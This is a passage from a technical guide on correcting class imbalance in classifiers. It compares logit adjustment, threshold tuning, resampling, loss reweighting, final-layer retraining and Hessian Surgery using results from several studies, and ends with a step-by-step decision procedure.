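A separate set doesn't help much if it has too few tail examples. *MONICA* warns that if the validation set is as skewed as the training data, some tail classes may have fewer than ten images in it, so a high validation score may not carry over to the test set. The ISIC-2019 percentages imply that Vigna and Bontemps tested on only 19 vascular lesions. Their weight-shifting method raised the number correct from 2 to 5. Even if no lesion went from right to wrong, all three changes would go the same way by chance one time in four.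 Chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 2 to 11 under logit adjustment, so the odd behaviour there was real.

Engineers can check whether a calibration set is large enough by resampling it with replacement 20 or more times and refitting the correction each time. If the best τ or a class's offset varies widely between refits, the set is too small to determine that value reliably. The best remedy is more labelled tail examples. Without them, one τ for all classes is safer than a separate offset for each, and τ = 1 needs no fitting.

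### Classes that look different in use

Logit adjustment can't account for a class whose examples look different in use than in training. Zhou, Wu and Yang point out in *Class and Attribute-Aware Logit Adjustment for Generalized Long-Tail Learning* that this problem arises when the examples within a class are unevenly spread over attributes such as background or pose.

Suppose 80% of the wolves in a training set stand in snow and the rest on grass, and the corrected model finds 90% of wolves in snow but only 30% of wolves on grass. Its recall for wolves is 78% on data like the training set. If only 20% of wolves stand in snow where the model is used, recall falls to 42%.

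A change in the class mix can't explain such a fall, because it doesn't affect recall. To find the cause, engineers can label a sample from actual use, apply the correction with the same offsets, and compare each class's recall with its recall on the test set. If a class's recall differs by more than chance would explain, its examples look different in use from those in the test set. Splitting the errors by background, camera or hospital may show how.

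Increasing τ is a poor remedy here because an offset large enough to correctly label the wolves on grass would also make the model label more dogs in snow as wolves. If the system records the background of every picture, engineers can fit separate offsets for snow and grass. Otherwise, the model needs training images that look like those it will classify in use.

### Signs and remedies

| Sign | Likely fault | Test | Remedy |
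|---|---|---|---|
| The rarest class gets fewer predictions as τ rises | Wrong sign or class order | Print each class's name, share and offset | Reverse the sign or reorder the offsets |
| Common classes collapse at a small τ | Offset added to probabilities | Check whether the scores add up to 1 | Take logarithms first |
| Rare classes match or beat frequent ones before correction | Model already balanced | Read the training recipe and allow negative τ in the search | Correct only the remaining bias |
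| τ-norm changes nothing or hurts tail classes | Norms don't fall from head to tail | List the norms by class size | Use logit adjustment |
| Accuracy is near 100% at every τ | Tuning on memorised images | Repeat the search on held-out images | Fit the temperature and τ there |
| The gain shrinks on new data | τ tuned on the test set | Choose on one half and measure on the other | Use a separate calibration set |
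| The best τ or offsets jump between redraws | Too few tail examples | Refit on 20 or more redrawn sets | Label more, or use one τ for all classes |
| A class's recall changes between testing and use | The class looks different | Compare recall by background or source | Fit offsets for each setting, or retrain |

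## Decide whether to rebalance or retrain instead

If a network has never learned to tell wolves on grass from dogs, correcting its scores won't help, and engineers have to change its training data, training loss or weights. These options take more effort, and in direct comparisons they often perform little better than a good output correction. Whether one is worth trying depends on what the engineers can still access and whether the model's scores already separate the classes.

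### What each option needs

The table counts training time in epochs. One epoch is a single pass over the training images.

| Option | Training data | Held-out labelled examples | Computing cost | Trying another setting | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit adjustment | Class counts only | None at τ = 1 | Arithmetic on the scores | Seconds, on saved logits | Remove the offsets |
| Learned offsets | None | Several per class | Under 30 seconds | Another fit | Remove the offsets |
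| Retraining the final layer | All of it, or its stored features | Enough to tune the training | 20 epochs of one layer | 20 more epochs | Restore the old layer |
| Resampling or reweighting with full retraining | All of it | Enough to tune the training | 200 epochs of the whole network | 200 more epochs | Restore the old model |
| Hessian Surgery | 128 to 256 images | About 1,900 to 5,000 | About 25 minutes for ten steps | Another run | Restore the old weights |

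The times and epoch counts come from different networks and machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Wang and colleagues, who built REPAIR, timed the learned offsets. The epoch counts for training the final layer and the feature extractor come from *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Vigna and Bontemps timed Hessian Surgery, their method of shifting a trained network's weights, on one ordinary processor.

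Tuning widens the gap in training time between retraining the final layer and retraining the whole network. Sun and colleagues tried 42 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for the final layer, for a total of 840 epochs. That is still practical if engineers give up random cropping and flipping, because they can then run the feature extractor once, store its features and train the final layer on those. The same search over a whole network would take 8,400 epochs, and each epoch would be far slower.

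People who use a model through an online service usually can't change its weights, so output correction may be their only option. It is also the easiest method to revise. If wolves become more common, engineers change one number per class in the target-mix formula.

### Thresholds against resampling with two classes

With two classes, output correction means choosing a threshold. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) compared this with resampling and class weights on 45 two-class tasks, with 1.5 to 178 common examples for every rare one. The experiment covered four model families and 2,025 fits. Musayev chose each threshold to maximize F1 on validation data, then measured F1 on separate test data.

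Threshold tuning raised F1 by 0.059 on average. It helped in 138 of the 180 pairs of task and model and hurt in 31. SMOTE, which creates artificial rare examples partway between real ones, raised F1 by 0.076 when combined with threshold tuning. The average hides a sharp split between the families:

| Model family | Tuning alone | SMOTE plus tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 | −0.009 |
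| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 | −0.021 |
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 | −0.039 |
| Small neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 | +0.135 |

SMOTE's advantage comes entirely from the neural network. Across the other three model families, tuning alone gained 0.067, class weights plus tuning 0.055, and SMOTE plus tuning 0.044. The network's result may also be partly due to how it was trained. Musayev used early stopping, which in this software library ends training when accuracy on a held-out part of the training data stops improving. On skewed data, a network can have high accuracy while ignoring the rare class, so training may have ended too soon. Balancing the data would prevent that, but training for longer might also prevent it.

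Musayev began with a single dataset of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. A random forest scored an F1 of 0.861 at the usual threshold of 0.5, 0.859 with a tuned threshold, and 0.838 with both SMOTE and tuning. Across the 45 tasks, random forests gained more from tuning than any other model family, so looking only at this dataset would have led to the wrong conclusion that they need no correction.

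With accurate probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the best F1 the model can reach, which helps explain the difference. Suppose a model flags 100 examples, 60 of them correctly, and there are 100 rare examples in all. Its F1 is 2 × 60 / (100 + 100) = 0.6. Flagging one more example that has a probability p of being rare adds 2p to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises only if p is above 0.3, half the current F1. The random forest on the payments data had an F1 of 0.86, which implies a best threshold of 0.43, and the tuned thresholds averaged 0.42. It had little to gain from tuning because its best threshold was already close to 0.5.

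The same rule suggests why calibration error did not predict how much tuning helped. Even a perfectly calibrated model needs a threshold of 0.3 if its best F1 is 0.6, so good calibration is no reason to keep 0.5. Across 540 runs, the correlation between calibration error and the gain in F1 was −0.09. The neural network had by far the largest calibration error and the smallest gain. Musayev had expected badly calibrated models to gain most, which would have given engineers a quick way to decide whether to tune, but recommends tuning every time, since it only takes one sweep over saved scores.

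The gain also depended on the imbalance:

| Common examples per rare one | Average gain in F1 from tuning |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | −0.009 |
| 5 to 15 | +0.045 |
| 15 to 40 | +0.120 |
| 40 to 100 | +0.100 |
| More than 100 | +0.045 |

Musayev suggests that the gain shrinks at the extreme end because the validation data holds too few rare examples to set a threshold. Mislabelled examples are another possible cause. Musayev requested artificial tasks with ratios as high as 1,000 to 1, but the most extreme task came out at 178 to 1. By default, the program that generates the tasks gives 1% of examples a random label, and half of those land in the rare class, which would lower the ratio by roughly this much. If Musayev kept the default, most "rare" examples in the most skewed tasks are mislabelled common ones, and no threshold could separate them from the other common examples.

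So the peak between 15 and 40 to 1 is only a rough guide. Thirty of the 45 tasks are artificial, and the 15 real ones come from only three collections: handwritten digits, breast tumours and wines. Ten of the 16 tasks in the second band use the digits, which are easy to classify and so leave little room for improvement. The SMOTE results also include a tuned threshold, so they don't isolate the effect of oversampling.

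In *Balancing the Scales*, Abdelhamid and Desai (2024) tested 15 kinds of model on 30 real datasets where the rare class made up 1% to 15% of the examples. Each of the 9,000 runs used only one treatment, with settings chosen for F1 on a tenth of the training data. Models trained with SMOTE or class weights kept the threshold of 0.5.

| Measure | No treatment | SMOTE | Class weights | Tuned threshold |
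|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.556 | 0.605 | 0.594 | 0.617 |
| Recall | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.609 | 0.693 |
| Precision | 0.676 | 0.575 | 0.636 | 0.597 |
| Accuracy | 0.938 | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.898 |
| Brier score | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.066 | 0.058 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Tuning the threshold does not change it, while SMOTE raised it by a third. Tuning had the highest F1 on 12 of the 30 datasets, SMOTE on 9 and class weights on 7, but the difference between tuning and SMOTE was not statistically significant. The two neural networks in this study did slightly better with a tuned threshold than with SMOTE (0.622 against 0.617, and 0.618 against 0.611), which is another reason to doubt that neural networks in general need oversampling.

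No treatment improved single decision trees. A fully grown tree gives most inputs a probability of 0 or 1, which may be why moving the threshold had no effect.

Neither study tested full logit adjustment. When one example in 30 belongs to the rare class, logit adjustment sets the threshold at about 3%, but the best threshold for F1 is often ten times as high. The evidence supports moving the threshold, but how far to move it depends on the performance measure.

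### Resampling and estimates of risk

Doctors often need a patient's actual risk, and resampling harms these estimates in a way that changing the decision threshold does not. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) studied 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumours, about 20% of them malignant. They fitted logistic regressions to four-fifths of the patients, using the original data and then data rebalanced by dropping benign cases, repeating malignant ones or applying SMOTE.

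All the models ranked patients about equally well, giving a randomly chosen patient with cancer a higher score than one without 79% to 80% of the time. But their risk estimates differed greatly. The average logit was correct to within 0.06 without resampling, but 1.32 to 1.50 too high after it.

The size of that error follows from the class ratio in the training data, where 19.2% of tumours were malignant, so the odds against cancer were 4.2 to 1. Balancing the data makes those odds even, which adds log 4.2, or about 1.44, to every patient's logit. A patient told that her risk is 50% then has a true risk of about 19%.

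At the usual threshold, the uncorrected logistic regression found 31% of cancers and correctly cleared 96% of benign tumours. Resampling raised the share of cancers found to about 70% and lowered the share of benign tumours cleared to about 76%. Lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 19.2% had about the same effect. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which counts the cancers a model finds and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. For a clinic that refers patients at an estimated risk of 30% or more, the resampled models had a negative net benefit, so referring nobody would have been better than using them.

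Dropping common cases also left only 1,036 of the 2,695 training patients, and the resulting model's predicted risks were too extreme as well as too high. In simulations with a 1% event rate, resampling never improved median performance at ranking patients, and dropping cases often made it worse.

These were simple models with few inputs, which gain little from a different mix of examples. Resampling can affect more flexible models differently. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a 2026 paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites work by Welvaars and colleagues in which resampling seemed to improve ranking for some algorithms but often made the models predict too many events. Engineers who resample to improve ranking should then recalibrate the probabilities on data with the natural class mix.

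### Retraining only the final layer

For deep networks, the fairest comparison holds the features fixed. Sun and colleagues trained one feature extractor on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, froze it, and tried ten treatments of the final layer. These are some of the accuracies on balanced test images:

| Treatment | All classes | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
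| None | 48.4% | 78.7% | 47.4% | 14.3% |
| Logit adjustment | 52.5% | 75.6% | 47.7% | 31.0% |
| τ-norm | 53.0% | 74.7% | 47.3% | 34.3% |
| Retrained with Balanced Softmax | 52.2% | 77.6% | 50.7% | 24.3% |
| Retrained with class-balanced loss | 53.3% | 70.9% | 50.3% | 36.4% |

Logit adjustment did as well as retraining the layer with Balanced Softmax and came within a point of class-balanced loss. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), reported 54.3% for class-balanced loss on the same features. The one-point difference between the two versions is as large as most of the gaps in the table. The paper also lists resampling, but with the same four numbers as no treatment, which looks like a copying error.

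Sun and colleagues got the best result, 54.9%, by retraining the layer with their own method. Their training labels give the true class a probability of about 3%, instead of the usual 100%, and each of the other 99 classes just under 1%. This keeps the logits small and, they argue, makes rare classes less sensitive to noise in training. Their method gained 6.5 points, while logit adjustment gained 4.0 without any training. The 2.5-point difference may slightly overstate the benefit of retraining, since Sun and colleagues report the best of five trials.

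Their other experiments suggest that the features matter more. With ordinary training of the feature extractor, accuracy was 41.6%, and retraining the final layer raised it to 45.2% at best. The extractor in the table, trained with carefully chosen weight decay, gave 48.4% before any correction. On ImageNet-LT, retraining the final layer reached 54.4%, while a method designed to learn better features reached 58.3%. Adding the new final layer to that method raised accuracy by 0.4 points.

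### Retraining the whole network

Weighting rare classes more heavily is the best-known way to retrain, but it may have almost no effect on deep networks. A large network can fit nearly all its training images, so the loss on each one approaches zero. Multiplying a near-zero loss on wolf images by 100 still leaves it near zero, so the boundary between wolves and dogs hardly moves. With an offset inside the loss instead, the network has to score rare classes higher to reach the same loss.

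Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, trained 32-layer networks for 200 epochs with several losses, five times each. These are the balanced errors at an imbalance factor of 100:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Class weights | Log-prior offset in the loss | Generalized logit-adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 27.2% | 28.0% | 22.3% | 20.7% |
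| CIFAR-100-LT | 61.5% | 62.2% | 56.2% | 53.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, long-tailed | 53.5% | 56.3% | 51.4% | 50.4% |

Class weights made the error slightly worse on all three datasets. The last column shows one of the paper's two new losses, which keeps the log-prior offset but replaces the logarithm in cross-entropy with a function that penalises very low probabilities less severely. Cortes and colleagues also tested a factor of 1,000, but the errors were lower than at 100, even though greater imbalance should make the task harder. They thinned the test images along with the training images, so some rare classes probably had no test images left.

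The experiments with the new loss didn't adjust any scores after training. Menon and colleagues did, using the same kind of network and getting nearly the same errors with cross-entropy. At the best τ, their error rates were 19.1% on CIFAR-10-LT and 57.9% on CIFAR-100-LT. Compared with this output correction, the new loss's error is 1.6 points higher with ten classes and 4.2 points lower with a hundred. The second gap is large enough to matter to someone who can retrain.

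Class weights can do much better when engineers fine-tune a network in stages. On the skin images of ISIC-2019, Vigna and Bontemps continued training a network with a class-balanced loss, starting with the final layer and then unfreezing the rest. They compared it with focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently, and with Hessian Surgery:

| Treatment | Balanced accuracy | Overall accuracy | Standard deviation of recall |
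|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 67.7% | 23.6 points |
| Fine-tuning with focal loss | 49.2% | 72.5% | 20.8 points |
| Hessian Surgery | 50.3% | 70.7% | 19.6 points |
| Class-balanced fine-tuning | 57.7% | 67.9% | 14.8 points |
| Class-balanced fine-tuning, then surgery | 58.0% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |

Class-balanced fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy by 14.5 points and left overall accuracy unchanged, but the figures in the fine-tuning row probably come from different test images than the other rows. The recall of 70.6% for vascular lesions is impossible with the 19 lesions that fit every other row (13 correct would be 68.4% and 14 would be 73.7%). A gain of this size is still believable, because the last row fits those images and reaches 58.0%. It is unclear how much surgery added to fine-tuning.

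Nor does the table show that retraining beats output correction on skin images, because the paper's run of logit adjustment probably contained a mistake.

### Edit the weights directly

Hessian Surgery is an attempt to change a trained network's features without retraining it. The Hessian describes how sharply the training loss curves when the weights move in each direction. In most directions the loss is nearly flat, and Vigna and Bontemps found that a long walk in such directions changed no class's recall by more than 0.2 points. A network with ten classes has about nine sharp directions, and moving along those helps some classes and hurts others. The method repeats four steps:

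1. Find the sharp directions, using a small batch of images. This took about 50 seconds for a network with 23.6 million weights.
2. Move the weights slightly forwards and backwards along each direction and record every class's recall on labelled images. This took about 90 seconds.
3. Choose the combination of moves that should help weak classes most, while costing no strong class more than about one point.
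4. Make the move, and cancel it if any class loses more than seven points or the spread of recall grows noticeably.

On the original, balanced CIFAR-10, surgery cut the standard deviation of recall from 8.6 points to 5.8 in one run. Fine-tuning reduced it to 7.8 with focal loss and 8.0 with class-balanced loss. The comparison with class-balanced loss is uninformative, because that loss gives equal weights to classes of equal size. Class offsets learned from the same 5,000 labelled images would have been a better comparison and take seconds to fit, but Vigna and Bontemps didn't test them.

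The method also scales badly to many classes. A hundred classes have 99 sharp directions, and storing them all takes about 9.4 gigabytes, so the CIFAR-100 experiment used only 45 and achieved very little. Further training can also undo the gains. After 15 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, the spread on CIFAR-10 was back at 8.6 points, so anyone who updates the model regularly would have to repeat the procedure each time.

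### A misplaced boundary or missing information

The card-payment data contains an example of each kind of fault. The random forest gave a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen honest payment 97% of the time. It had already learned to recognize fraud, and SMOTE raised the figure by less than one point. Gradient boosting reached only 79%, with an F1 of 0.589. Tuning its threshold added just 0.057 to F1, because a threshold doesn't change how the payments are ranked. The fault was in its training, so it had to be retrained. SMOTE plus tuning raised the ranking figure to 97% and F1 to 0.842.

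Long-tailed image networks usually have both a misplaced decision boundary and features that separate rare classes poorly. Logit adjustment moves the boundary, which is why it performs about as well as Balanced Softmax. Retraining the final layer can also use information in the features that the old layer ignored. If the features don't distinguish a wolf from a jackal, the network needs full retraining. If the training set has only three pictures of jackals, it probably needs more of them first.

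### A decision procedure

1. Write down the measure that matters, the class mix expected in use and the cost of each kind of error. If the mix matches the training data and all errors are equally serious, leave a well-calibrated model alone.
2. Correct the outputs. With two classes, tune the threshold on held-out data for the chosen measure. With more, start with logit adjustment at τ = 1, and learn offsets if there are enough labelled examples. First check that training hasn't already corrected the bias.
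3. Stop if the corrected model meets the target. If it doesn't, list the classes that still fail and calculate how often a true example of each one outscores examples of its closest rival.
4. If a failing class ranks well, its boundary is still in the wrong place. Return to its offset, or collect more calibration examples to fit it.
5. If the class ranks poorly and the training data is available, store the features and retrain the final layer. Compare the result with the corrected model, since beating the uncorrected one proves little.
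6. If that fails too, look for more examples of the class, then retrain the whole network with the log-prior offset in its loss. Plain class weights are a poor first choice for a network that fits its training data perfectly. Engineers who were going to retrain anyway can start here, because the offset adds almost nothing to the cost.
7. Treat Hessian Surgery as an experiment for cases where offsets have failed and full retraining is impossible, and keep the old weights.
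8. After any retraining, discard the old offsets and measure the bias again. If people will read the probabilities, recalibrate them on data with the natural class mix.
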